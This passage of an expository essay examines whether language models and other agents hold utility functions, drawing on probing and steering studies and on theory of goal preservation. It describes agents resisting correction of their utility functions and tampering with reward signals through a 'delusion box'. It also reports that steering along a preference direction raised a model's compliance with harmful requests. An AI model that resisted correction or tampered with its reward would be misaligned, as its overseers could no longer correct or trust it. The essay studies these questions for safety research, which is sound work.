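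Several controls used the same tasks and judges. One added a strong appeal to do well after one of the prompts. In another, one prompt described the model as "world-class" and the other described it as "skilled". A third compared a prompt offering an outcome that almost any model would have learned to avoid with a prompt that had no sponsor.

| Version of the prompt | Compared with | Share of comparisons won | 95% interval |
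|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Appeal to do well | No appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" | "Skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Offering the models preferred outcomes made no detectable difference, with no clear benefit in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The appeal to do well helped in 25 of the 28, so the models could do better work and the judges could recognise it. Models offered a high-ranked outcome also did no better than models offered nothing. This second comparison matters because even a low-ranked outcome can be worth winning, since saving lives in the least favoured country is better than saving none.

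This counts heavily against reading the fitted numbers as general motives, but it doesn't show that the models violate the VNM axioms. For an expected utility maximiser, the benefit of trying harder is the increase in its chance of winning, multiplied by the probability that the sponsor will pay and by how much better the funded outcome is than no funding. A model that treats the promise as fiction therefore has no reason to try harder, however much it favours the outcome. The harmful offers did affect the work, which suggests that models don't ignore such promises. Still, those offers may have triggered habits from safety training that don't involve weighing consequences.

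The models' choices could also fit a broader utility function, in which carrying out the user's instructions matters far more than which country a sponsor helps. The rankings of countries would then affect a model's choice only when the question gives it no other basis for choosing. Experiments on other kinds of behaviour give this some support. Slama and others, cited by Zhou and Ackerman, found that models' measured preferences predicted their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Advice about where to give money is close to the original questions. When a model translates a text, its ranking of countries gives it no reason to prefer one wording over another, except through a promise that it may not believe.

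## Is there a utility-like quantity inside trained networks?

Utilities fitted to a language model's answers can predict those answers well even if nothing inside the model resembles them, just as u fits the delivery robot that has only a threshold for breakages. A realist therefore has to look inside the network. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) uses three tests for an *evaluative representation*, which represents how favourable something is to the model in its current situation. Representing an ice cream as good is evaluative, while representing it as cold is only descriptive. An evaluative representation should predict what the model chooses, change when the model's preference changes even if the option stays the same, and change the model's choices when researchers alter it.

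The last test matters because a stored table of values can predict every choice an agent makes without causing any of them. The robot's table, for example, had no effect on its choices because the robot consulted only its saved list of answers.

### Probes and steering

When a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of activations. A *probe* is a small model that researchers train on such lists after the network's own training is over. The usual kind is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

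score = w·x + b,

where x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Suppose there are only two activations, x = (2, −1), with w = (0.5, 1) and b = 0.3. The score is 1 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.3. Training adjusts w and b until the scores match some quantity of interest, such as the utilities fitted to the model's choices.

The weights also define a direction. *Steering* means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the network runs. In the example, adding w once changes x to (2.5, 0) and raises the score to 1.55. Adding w always raises the score, so the increase isn't evidence of anything. The experiment tests whether the network's behaviour also changes.

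A probe may succeed by computing the answer itself from raw information about the input, which would reveal little about how the network works. Researchers check for this by training the same kind of probe on an untrained network. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes this control for a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. A small nonlinear probe identified what was on each square with an error rate of about 2%, but similar probes failed on a network with random weights. Training had therefore put information about the board into the network. The researchers tested separately whether the network used this information to predict moves.

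A probe may also predict a model's preferences without having found anything that evaluates the tasks. If a model dislikes harmful requests and likes writing stories, for example, a probe that only detects a task's topic will predict the model's choices fairly well.

### Predicting preferences

Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's fitted utility from the model's activations as it processed the outcome's description. The probes became more accurate in larger models, where they predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted to each outcome separately. This is good evidence that the activations contain information about utility, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information, or whether the probes picked up descriptive features that correlate with being preferred.

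Gilg and colleagues tried to settle both questions in two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They had each model choose which of two tasks to complete, instead of asking it about states of the world. The 6,000 tasks included real requests from chatbot users, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They fitted a utility to each task, used 4,000 tasks to train the probe and 1,000 to tune it, and kept the last 1,000 for testing.

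The probe's scores on the test tasks correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen, accounting for about 75% and 89% of the variation. The researchers also sorted the tasks into 14 topics and tested the probe on each topic after training it on the other 13. The correlations fell only slightly, to 0.834 and 0.872, so the probe's predictions did not depend only on topics in its training data.

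As a further check, they trained a probe on a text encoder, a separate network that turns text into lists of numbers and plays no part in the choice. This probe predicted the same utilities less accurately, and the gap was larger on unfamiliar topics. A network that represents language well may also represent what people generally consider good, so the encoder isn't a purely descriptive baseline. But if the model's activations contained only a description of the task, one would expect the two probes to do about equally well.

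The second test changes the preference and keeps the task the same. The researchers added instructions such as "you adore cheese", or the opposite, to the prompt. The resulting changes in the probe's scores had a correlation of about 0.95 with the changes in the model's choices among tasks about the targeted subjects. In a subtler version, the researchers changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography so that the character either loved or disliked some subject. The probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

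The most striking case involves a persona, a character that the prompt tells the model to play. The researchers paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless request on the same topic and supplied an answer that complied with each request. They recorded the score at the end of the answer. The table gives the average score for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones.

| Probe trained on | Default assistant | Evil persona |
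|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| The text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Under the evil persona, the probe on Gemma's activations scored harmful tasks above harmless ones, although the requests and answers were the same as before. The encoder also received the persona prompt, but its probe still scored the harmless tasks higher. We would expect this if Gemma's direction carries an evaluation and the encoder's mostly carries a description. However, the ranking did not reverse in every test. On Qwen, and on Gemma when the researchers took the score at the end of the request instead of the answer, the gap only shrank towards zero.

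### Changing the choice

To test whether the direction affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to Gemma's activations for the words of one task and subtracted it from those for the other. They tested 150 pairs of tasks, each in both orders. At a strength of 6% of the activations' average size, the model's probability of choosing a task was about 0.99 when they added the direction to that task's activations and about 0.01 when they subtracted it. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The researchers chose the 6% limit after seeing the results, but an effect this large hardly depends on that choice.

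They could not repeat it on Qwen.

| Result | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with utilities at the steered layer | 0.874 | 0.946 |
| Change in the chance of choosing the steered task | 0.94 | 0.06 |

The probe was more accurate on Qwen than on Gemma, yet steering Qwen did almost nothing, even at 40 times the usual strength. The Qwen test was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks. Qwen also sends its input through different specialised parts of the network, and steering along a single direction tends to work poorly in such models. The method may therefore have failed to change a utility-like quantity that does exist. Still, a realist who had seen only the probe results would have been more confident that Qwen had such a quantity than that Gemma did.

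When the researchers deleted the direction from Gemma's activations, the model made the same choice in 98% to 99% of pairs, compared with 75% to 96% when they deleted a random direction. So adding the direction can control a choice, but Gemma doesn't need it to choose. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the computation is spread over many directions. Similarly, if the delivery robot kept several copies of its values, it could lose one without changing roads. A less favourable reading is that steering works through a mechanism Gemma seldom uses.

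Another experiment helps show where in the network the choice happens. The researchers ran Gemma on a pair of tasks, then replaced its activations at the marker that ends the user's turn with those from a run with the same pair in the opposite order. Doing this at any one of layers 28 to 34 reversed the choice more than half of the time. From layer 35 onwards it had almost no effect, although probes could still predict preferences accurately there. The activations in these later layers apparently still hold a record of the preference that the rest of the network no longer uses.

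Even the results on Gemma don't identify a VNM utility function, because the utilities came from choices between tasks offered for certain. A suitable experiment would offer the model an even chance of either of two tasks and check whether the gamble's score is halfway between the scores of the two tasks. If it is, researchers could steer one task's score and see whether the model's choices among gambles shift by the amount that expected utility predicts.

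### Whose preferences?

If a direction ranks harmless tasks higher when the model plays the default assistant and harmful tasks higher when it plays an evil character, it doesn't represent a fixed set of values. Gilg and colleagues compared two explanations. The direction might represent what the assistant would prefer, whichever character the model is playing. Or different characters might share some of the machinery that represents their preferences.

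They tested this on Gemma with the assistant and six other characters, including a mathematician who hates creative writing and a slacker who avoids effort. The evil character's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the assistant's, so a probe that measured only the assistant's preferences should have predicted the evil character's slightly worse than chance. Instead, the probe's scores had a correlation of +0.243 with the evil character's preferences. This counts against the first explanation, but the correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variation, so the sharing is far from complete.

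Steering works better across characters than prediction does. The same direction moved the average chance of choosing the steered task from about 0.05 to about 0.95 across six prompted characters. It could make the evil character choose a harmless task, which is hard to explain if the direction only makes the model follow its persona prompt more closely. But on open-ended questions, steering made the evil character more evil, while the assistant stayed at the bottom of the evilness scale at every strength. The direction seems to push the model towards whatever the current character favours.

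Results are mixed for characters created by further training rather than by a prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the ordinary model predicted the preferences of all eleven retrained characters better than the ordinary model's own utilities did. But when Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist, the probe trained on the assistant had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the probe trained on the sadist had a correlation of 0.05 with the assistant's, though each probe worked well on its own character. Qwen's sadist may have acquired preferences that it represents in a new way, or larger models may keep their characters more separate.

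Gilg and colleagues found that errors in the probes' scores leaned mainly towards the character used for training, and no more towards the assistant than towards several other characters. This counts against one version of the popular view that a single agent with preferences of its own plays all these characters. If that agent's preferences resembled the assistant's, scores from probes trained on other characters should have leaned towards the assistant. The results don't rule out a hidden agent with quite different preferences, but they show no sign of one.

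So it is safer to attribute the preferences to a model playing a particular character than to the model alone. This is consistent with the finding that a fear prompt changed one model's choices between gambles. An engineer who trained a probe on the assistant character and used it to look for dangerous preferences could misread the same model when it plays another character, because a high score means "good by the current character's standards".

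### A network that plans

Game-playing networks are easier to study because researchers know the game's rules and the exact reward. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level impossible. The network learned by trial and error, without any built-in procedure for predicting the effects of its moves.

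Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for every square, whether a box would later leave it and, if so, in which direction the next one would go. The probes did far better on the network's activations than on the board alone. They then built levels with a short and a long route, and steered the network toward the long route by marking squares on the short one as squares it would never use. Depending on the layer, the network walked the long way in 90% to 99% of cases and pushed a box the long way in 56% to 81%. Steering with directions from random probes worked in only 4% to 34% of cases.

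The network thus represents a plan and acts on it. But a plan specifies where the boxes will go, not how good it would be for them to get there. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, came closer to finding a value. They studied another network of the same design and found groups of activations, which they call *path channels*, laid out like a map of the board. A high number on a square in a "right" channel means a box there will go right.

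The network builds its plan in these channels. It extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a path runs into a wall, a negative number spreads back along it and erases it. If two paths compete for the same box, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels the network solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Part of this difference comes from the number of channels erased, but erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%.

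Taufeeque and colleagues compare these numbers to a value function, since evidence for or against a path spreads along it and the network picks the path with the higher number. They note, however, that the path channels don't take length into account. Each step in the game reduces the reward by 0.1, so an accurate value function would score a longer solution lower. The network still usually prefers short paths, because it extends each path by a few squares at a time and a short one connects the box to the target first. The researchers used this knowledge to make the network take the longer of two paths.

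In ordinary levels, the network's choices fit a utility function that subtracts a penalty for every step, but the path channels contain no number for that penalty. The preference for fewer steps comes from the order in which the network finishes its calculations, much as one robot's preference for the slow road came from a threshold. The network does have an output labelled "value" that estimates future reward, but a separate output picks the move, so the "value" output is the wrong place to look for the network's values. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the "value" output probably works by counting active squares in the path channels.

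Examining a network's internals can also correct a mistaken guess about its values. The Sokoban network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, even though every step reduces its reward. Someone who saw only the moves might conclude that it values walking or gives no weight to the lost reward. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the network's plan becomes longer and better during these first steps, so the walking gives it more time to compute.

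### Expecting success and wanting it

A network could contain a value function, which estimates future reward, without containing a utility function over outcomes. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for value estimates in language models that solve mathematics problems. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the value of an unfinished solution is the probability that the model will reach the correct answer.

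They found that a probe could predict success from fewer than 1% of the activations in a layer, before the model had written any of its answer. They call these activations *value neurons*. When they set the top 1% to zero in each of four layers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one layer at a time, its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%. Setting randomly chosen neurons to zero left it at 74.6%. In the one layer where they also tested two sets of factual questions, accuracy rose slightly on one and fell slightly on the other.

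Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. If they do, removing them could damage the model's reasoning whether or not they represent reward. The experiment also falls short of the third test for an evaluative representation. A person who loses the ability to do algebra will get worse marks but may still want good ones. To show that a model chooses by its value neurons, researchers would have to raise or lower the neurons' activity and see whether the model abandons one line of reasoning for another.

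Even a perfect value estimate here would mix belief with utility, as the delivery robot's estimates for its two roads did. A hard problem may start with a value of 0.2 and an easy one with 0.9, though a correct answer is equally good in both cases. The estimate may also involve no utility, since a model can predict that its answer will be right without preferring right answers, just as a weather forecaster can predict rain without wanting it. One could test for this by instructing the model to get problems wrong on purpose. A signal that tracks expected correctness should then fall, while one that tracks how well the model is meeting its current aims should stay high.

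Xu and colleagues also borrow the term *dopamine neurons* from neuroscience, using it for neurons that track the change in expected success from one paragraph to the next. If a paragraph contains a key step and raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.4 to 0.9, the signal is +0.5. A serious mistake makes the signal negative. Brain cells that release dopamine respond in a similar way to rewards that are better or worse than expected. Mazeika and colleagues also compare their probe results to findings in other species, citing a 2014 paper by William Stauffer, Armin Lak and Wolfram Schultz whose title reports that these dopamine responses reflect *marginal utility*, the extra utility of getting a little more of something. The comparison makes it plausible that a system that learns from reward could carry a signal related to utility. But a recording that tracks utility, like a probe, doesn't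 by itself show whether choices depend on the signal, and a result about brains can't show that for a language model.

### How each view reads a positive result

Suppose researchers found a direction that passed all three tests in many models, and whose value for a gamble was the probability-weighted average of its values for the possible outcomes. For a constructivist, this would explain how the models come to have their preferences, but wouldn't change what their utility functions are. If the direction responded differently to two versions of a task, though, that would be a reason to count the versions as different outcomes.

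A realist would treat the direction as a good candidate for the utility function. Under structural realism, the scale of the scores wouldn't matter. It is more of a problem that removing the direction has little or no effect on Gemma. A realist could say that utility is spread over a group of directions and that the probe found only one of them, but would then need to delete the whole group and show that this disrupts the model's choices in the way we would expect if it had lost its preferences.

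Those who regard stored values as tools would judge the direction by how well it serves the designer. Steering Gemma upwards along it raised the model's compliance with a set of harmful requests from 0% to 65%, so its refusals can depend on the same direction as its choice of tasks. The developers want the model to refuse such requests whatever character it plays, so a value that changes with the character is a poor tool for that purpose, even if it predicts the character's choices well.

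These experiments give only weak support to Omohundro's prediction that capable agents will store their utility function. Probes are more accurate in larger models, as the prediction would suggest. But the prediction was about systems that redesign themselves, and the experiments don't show any model using its own preference direction to do that. Researchers also needed thousands of tasks and a probe to find such a direction. A system that used an explicit statement of its goals when editing its own code or training a successor would be better evidence.

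## Which values are preserved when an agent changes?

An agent that can rewrite its own code could change what it stores, what it prefers, or both. Omohundro calls the utility function the most precious part of a system. He predicts that a robot built to win chess games would resist anyone who tried to make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. In *The Basic AI Drives*, he expects almost all systems to protect their utility functions.

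"Utility function" could mean the values an agent stores or the values implied by its choices. If an engineer changes the delivery robot's points table from 10, 6 and 0 to 10, 6 and −10, and removes the safety routine that subtracted points for risky plans, the stored values change but the robot still chooses the same roads. If the engineer instead keeps the original table and only deletes the routine, the numbers that look most like a utility function stay the same, but the robot's choices change. On a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, a late parcel is now worth 0.6 to the robot instead of 0.8, so it takes the fast road where it used to take the slow one. By the robot's original preferences, only the second change is a loss.

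Omohundro expects an agent to protect its preferences because the best way to get more of what it values is to keep pursuing it. But the agent has a reason to protect its stored values only if its later choices depend on them.

### Judging the future by present or later standards

Even that reason depends on how the agent evaluates its plans, as Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) showed in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step in their model, an agent chooses both an action in the world and the utility function it will use from the next step onwards.

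Suppose an agent's utility function counts paperclips, and the agent expects to make 100 if it keeps that function. It could instead adopt a function that returns 1,000 whatever happens, but then it would have no reason to make paperclips. The table uses Everitt and colleagues' names for three kinds of agent.

| Agent | How it evaluates the change | Stay the same | Adopt the new function |
|---|---|---|---|
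| Realistic | By its present function, predicting how its changed self will act | 100 | 0 |
| Ignorant | By its present function, assuming that it will act as it does now | 100 | 100 |
| Hedonistic | By the function it will have at the time | 100 | 1,000 |

The realistic agent refuses the change, while the hedonistic agent makes it. The ignorant agent sees no difference, so it may make the change by accident and never notice the loss.

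In symbols, let h₁, h₂ and so on be the agent's history after each step, and let uₖ be the function it holds when it chooses its action at step k. At the first step, the realistic agent maximises the expected value of

u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …,

while the hedonistic agent maximises the expected value of

u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …

Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it set its utility function to "return 1", the highest value their model allows. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a hedonistic agent then expects a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and it can't get a higher total by playing chess.

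A constructivist could say that this agent never valued winning, even though it seems to have abandoned its values. Its preferences among plans always fitted a function of the numbers it would later compute, like those of the program that maximises whatever its Utility variable will hold. It kept those preferences when it discarded the stored function. A realist may find the case harder, because the stored chess function helped cause the agent's moves until the agent found the bug.

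Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. A successor policy that would do worse in some possible situation lowers the expected total utility, so the agent doesn't choose it. The same reasoning applies to each later change of policy. The guarantee covers only situations that can arise if the agent follows its plan. Hibbard (2011) had already proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions*, that an agent which changes itself only for a strict improvement will never change.

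Under the stronger theorem, an agent can still rewrite its stored function. Any policy is optimal for a function that assigns maximum utility to following it, which is how Shah built a utility function for the twitching robot. The paperclip agent could replace its count of paperclips with a function that rewards following its current policy, and it would make as many paperclips as before. Everitt and colleagues consider this freedom useful because some rewrites make an agent faster without making its choices worse.

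Forbidding changes to the code would not have the same effect as a realistic evaluation. Omohundro considers giving a system a revulsion to modifying itself, and expects the system to get round this by building other agents or adding a new layer of software on top of the old one. The original code would be intact but would no longer control what happens.

Realistic agents also have drawbacks. If designers make a mistake in the original utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. An agent meant to learn its values may prefer to stop learning, because any later revision is a loss by its present function. It may also remove its built-in habit of exploring if that habit lowers its expected utility.

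### Changing stored values to get more of what one values

Suppose a bargainer cares only about money. An honest partner would leave it with 5, and a partner who cheats would leave it with 2. Punishing a cheat would cost it 1 and leave it with only 1, so it would never carry out the punishment. The partner knows this, so the partner cheats.

The bargainer now adds 3 points for punishing a cheat to its stored function and shows the partner its code. Punishment would score 1 + 3 = 4, which is more than 2, so the threat is credible. The partner deals honestly and the bargainer gets 5, so changing its stored values was the right decision by its original function.

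The change is a gamble if the partner may not notice it. Let q be the probability that the partner notices and is deterred. Otherwise the partner cheats, and the bargainer takes revenge, which leaves it with 1. It expects 5q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 4q, which is more than 2 if q is above one quarter.

Omohundro lists commitments like this among his exceptions and credits Carl Shulman with the idea. He also gives the more artificial example of a system that values the time during which the function stored inside it has the value zero. That system can get what it values only by replacing the function. He adds that a very poor system might accept payment to make promoting a marketer's products one of its goals, and that a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid being destroyed.

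The theorems about goal preservation don't apply to the bargainer. Everitt and colleagues assume that what an agent perceives never depends on how it has modified itself, and Hibbard assumes that the environment can't read or write the agent's program. The bargainer's commitment works because its partner reads its program.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018) recommends another strategic change, in which agents add a "meaningless" goal to their utility function to avoid the worst results if someone carries out a threat. For example, an agent might come to care intensely that nobody deletes a certain worthless file. If extortionists then threaten the file instead of people, carrying out the threat does no harm according to the agent's original utility function.

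A constructivist would judge whether the bargainer's utility function has changed by looking at its preferences. Before the rewrite, it preferred keeping 2 to paying for revenge on someone who had cheated it, and now it prefers the revenge. No function of money alone fits this new preference, so its VNM function has changed, even if nobody ever cheats it and the difference never shows in its behaviour. But its earlier preferences among whole plans, including the plan to become vengeful, did fit a function of money. Under that earlier function, installing the new one was better than keeping the old one.

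For a realist, whether the bargainer's utility has changed depends on how it produces its revenge. If it adds points for revenge to the numbers it averages, its utility has changed. It could instead install a routine that punishes cheats automatically, without using those numbers. Its utility would then still be money, and it would only have given up control over one action, like someone who hands their car keys to a friend before drinking.

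These two designs respond the same way when a partner cheats, but differ if somebody then offers to remove their vengefulness. The bargainer that awards points for revenge refuses, because revenge scores 4 and letting the matter go scores 2. The bargainer with the automatic routine accepts if it can, because for it revenge scores only 1. A partner who expected such an offer would not fear the routine, so a commitment is more secure if it changes what the agent wants.

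Those who see stored values as tools can treat the bargainer's earlier self as the designer. The earlier self gave the later self a different objective because this led to better results, much as Sorg and colleagues rewarded their simulated bird for novelty to get it to eat more worms.

### Tampering with the measure of success

An agent can also keep its utility function but change the information that the function receives. In Omohundro's example, a chess robot whose utility is the number in its register of wins can increase that number without playing chess, like the program that overwrites its Utility variable. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, and their theorem doesn't rule it out. A realistic agent that values a reward signal has no reason to replace its utility function, but it may have a strong reason to take control of the signal.

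Hibbard describes an argument by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau about a "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its own observations. Suppose an agent can earn an average reward of 0.7 honestly, or a constant 1 with the box, and believes with probability P that the box exists. Looking for the box is worth at least P, while ignoring it is worth at most 0.7P + (1 − P), allowing for a perfect score if there is no box. With P = 0.6, these bounds are 0.6 and 0.82, so they don't show that looking for the box is better. With P = 0.9, they are 0.9 and 0.73, so the agent should look for it. Exploration can make the agent almost certain that the box exists.

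An agent that uses the box preserves both its stored function and its preferences, since it only ever valued the reward signal. Using the box harms only the designer's objective, so making the agent protect its utility function more strongly would not help.

The usual remedy is to define utility by the state of the world instead of the reward signal. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that an agent has an incentive to tamper with the signal if its utility equals the observed reward, but has no such incentive if its utility depends only on the part of the world that tampering does not affect. An agent cannot observe the state of the world directly, so Hibbard proposes that it first learn a model of its environment and then compute utility from the model. He compares this with his concern for his dogs. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting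 in the kitchen, and he would avoid anything that stopped him from knowing how they really were.

In one of his examples, the environment contains a variable that is either true or false. The variable takes a new random value every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. The agent's utility is 1 when it has correctly guessed the variable's next value and 0 otherwise. The agent can observe the variable directly through a sensor, or set the sensor to show any value it chooses.

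An agent that keeps watching is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so its average utility is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it controls the sensor, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5, so it leaves the sensor alone. An agent whose utility depended on matching the sensor could set the reading in advance and score 1 every time.

Hibbard's case rests on two small examples, not a general proof. The agents in these examples keep observing because their worlds are partly random and they need new information. Hibbard acknowledges that in a fully predictable world, an agent that had learned an accurate model would gain nothing from further observation.

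His method also makes the utility function harder to write, because programmers must define it before the agent has learned its model. They have to describe what matters and rely on the agent to find something in its model that fits that description. If the utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy, the agent has to identify both the man and his health in its model, and it may find no match or several.

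### When an agent's concepts change

Hibbard's agent evaluates a change to its utility function by predicting the consequences. It can't evaluate a new model of the world that way, because its predictions come from the old model. Instead, it has to judge models by how well they explain its history. An agent can therefore protect its utility function perfectly and still adopt a model that doesn't contain the things the function refers to.

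Peter de Blanc uses the term *ontological crisis* for what happens when an agent replaces its ontology, the set of states and objects in its model, but its utility function is still defined in terms of the old one. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, he imagines an agent that learned classical physics and has to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. It can't apply its old utility function until it translates the function into the new terms.

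An agent that values only its own observations avoids this problem, because the set of possible observations stays the same when its theory changes. The problem doesn't arise in the theorem of Everitt and colleagues for the same reason, as they define utility on histories of actions and observations. But an agent that values only its observations may have reason to tamper with what it observes. If designers make utility depend on the world instead, they have to work out how to translate it into the agent's new theory.

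In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. The right end has utility 1 and every other cell has utility 0. The agent then learns that the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc first writes each model as a set of tables that give the probability of reaching each cell after each move, and of seeing each view from each cell. A program then searches for a translation from the new cells to the old and another from the old to the new. A cell may translate to a single cell or to several with different probabilities.

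The program tests a pair of translations by using each model to imitate the other. For example, in the new model, moving right from cell 2 always leads to cell 3. To predict this with the old model, the program translates new cell 2 to old cell 2, moves right to old cell 3, and translates back. In de Blanc's best solution, this gives a 0.28 chance of new cell 3 and a 0.72 chance of new cell 4. The penalty for this prediction is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which compares two probability distributions. Here it is −ln(0.28), or about 1.3, while a perfect prediction has a penalty of 0.

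The program adds up these penalties for every cell, move and view, in both directions, and adjusts the translations a little at a time to lower the total. Some error always remains, because four cells can't match five exactly. De Blanc ran the search ten times from random starting points and kept the best result.

Finally, each new cell gets the average utility of the old cells it translates to. The table's last column applies the same translation to a different set of old utilities: 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.

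| New cell | Translates to | Utility, if only the right end counts | Utility, with the other values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | old cell 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | old cell 2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | old cells 2 and 3, about equally | 0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | old cell 3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | old cell 4 | 1 | 1 |

The agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc notes that stopping one cell short is barely defensible, on the grounds that the corridor is longer than the agent thought. The old preferences don't determine which choice is right, because they don't rank lotteries over the five new cells. For a constructivist, the agent's utility for the new cells depends on the preferences it forms about them. A realist could count the translation procedure as part of what the agent values, since it helps determine the agent's later choices.

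De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt. It works only for models with a finite number of states, assumes the agent keeps the same sensors and movements, and takes too much computation for large models. The search may also stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best.

Another difficulty is that the method matches states by how they behave and look, and ignores the reasons for valuing them. A faster program wouldn't solve this. Suppose the delivery robot learns that some parcels have damaged contents in an undamaged box. These look and move like intact parcels to its sensors, so the method would probably translate them as intact, even though the company would count them as broken.

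### Specifying goals

Designers who want an agent to have certain preferences can write a function, reward behaviour or train the agent on stated principles. These methods specify different things, so they can fail in different ways.

Writing a utility function into an agent sets a stored value, but the agent's preferences may not match it. Suppose the delivery company wants the robot to value a late parcel at 0.95, and an engineer changes the 6 in the table to 9.5. The safety routine is still there, so the robot acts as if an on-time parcel were worth 10, a late one 9.5 and a broken one −10. Adding 10 and dividing by 20 rescales these values to run from 0 to 1, which puts a late parcel at 0.975. If the fast road has a 0.03 chance of a breakage, it is worth 0.97, so the robot takes the slow road. At the 0.95 the company wanted, it would have taken the fast one.

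Rewarding behaviour fixes choices in the situations that training covers. Suppose the company rewards a robot for taking the fast road when the chance of a breakage is 0.02, and the slow road when it is 0.25. Any value for a late parcel between 0.75 and 0.98 leads to the right choice at both forks. A robot that started with 0.8 would earn full reward without moving towards 0.95, and the error would appear only at a fork where the chance of a breakage is between those two.

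Developers can also write principles in ordinary language and train a language model on answers that follow them. This training most directly determines what the model says when a principle comes up. A principle such as "never risk a parcel to save a few minutes" is a specification in Hibbard's sense, because the model has to connect "risk" and "a few minutes" with concepts it has learned, and it may connect them differently than the people who wrote the principle did. Zhou and Ackerman found that models work no harder for outcomes they rank highly, which suggests that a model may also recite the principle correctly while something else governs what it does.

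A written function is easy to inspect, and rewarding an agent's behaviour tests its actual choices. Principles can apply to situations that the programmer didn't anticipate and the training examples didn't cover. Combining these methods helps most when a failure in one would be visible as a conflict with another, for example when a model endorses a principle and then breaks it in a test.

### What language models report about changing their values

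Mazeika and colleagues looked for signs of goal preservation in language models' answers. They took pairs of outcomes where a model preferred one to the other, and described a future in which that preference was reversed. Then they fitted a utility to that future, along with the ordinary outcomes. For example, if a model strongly prefers a fall in global poverty to receiving a kayak, the fitted utility measures how much it dislikes a future in which it would prefer the kayak.

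The "corrigibility score" is the correlation between how much more utility a model originally assigns to one outcome than another and the utility it assigns to having that preference reversed. A lower score means that the model tends to assign less utility to reversing its strong preferences than its weak ones. Scores fell as models became more capable.

A realistic agent would give answers like these, because it judges a future self by its present values. But a model may also recognise that a future in which it cares more about kayaks than poverty sounds bad, without applying that judgement to any decision about its own training. Mazeika and colleagues state that their results don't show models actively resisting changes to their values.

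They also tried to change a model's values. They had language models play citizens with varied profiles drawn from US census data, forming a simulated citizens' assembly, and collected the assembly's preferences. They then used *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct match those preferences. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

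In open-ended questions, the share of answers that matched the outcome with the highest fitted utility fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. Mazeika and colleagues take this to mean that the model largely kept using its utilities. This is weak evidence, because the share was low to begin with. The experiment shows that developers can change the utility function that fits a model's answers, but not how much the model's other behaviour will change as a result.

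### How stable values are under further training

More recent experiments follow models through several stages of training and test how far values from one stage survive the next. Trainers make all the changes, so the experiments don't test whether an agent would protect its own values.

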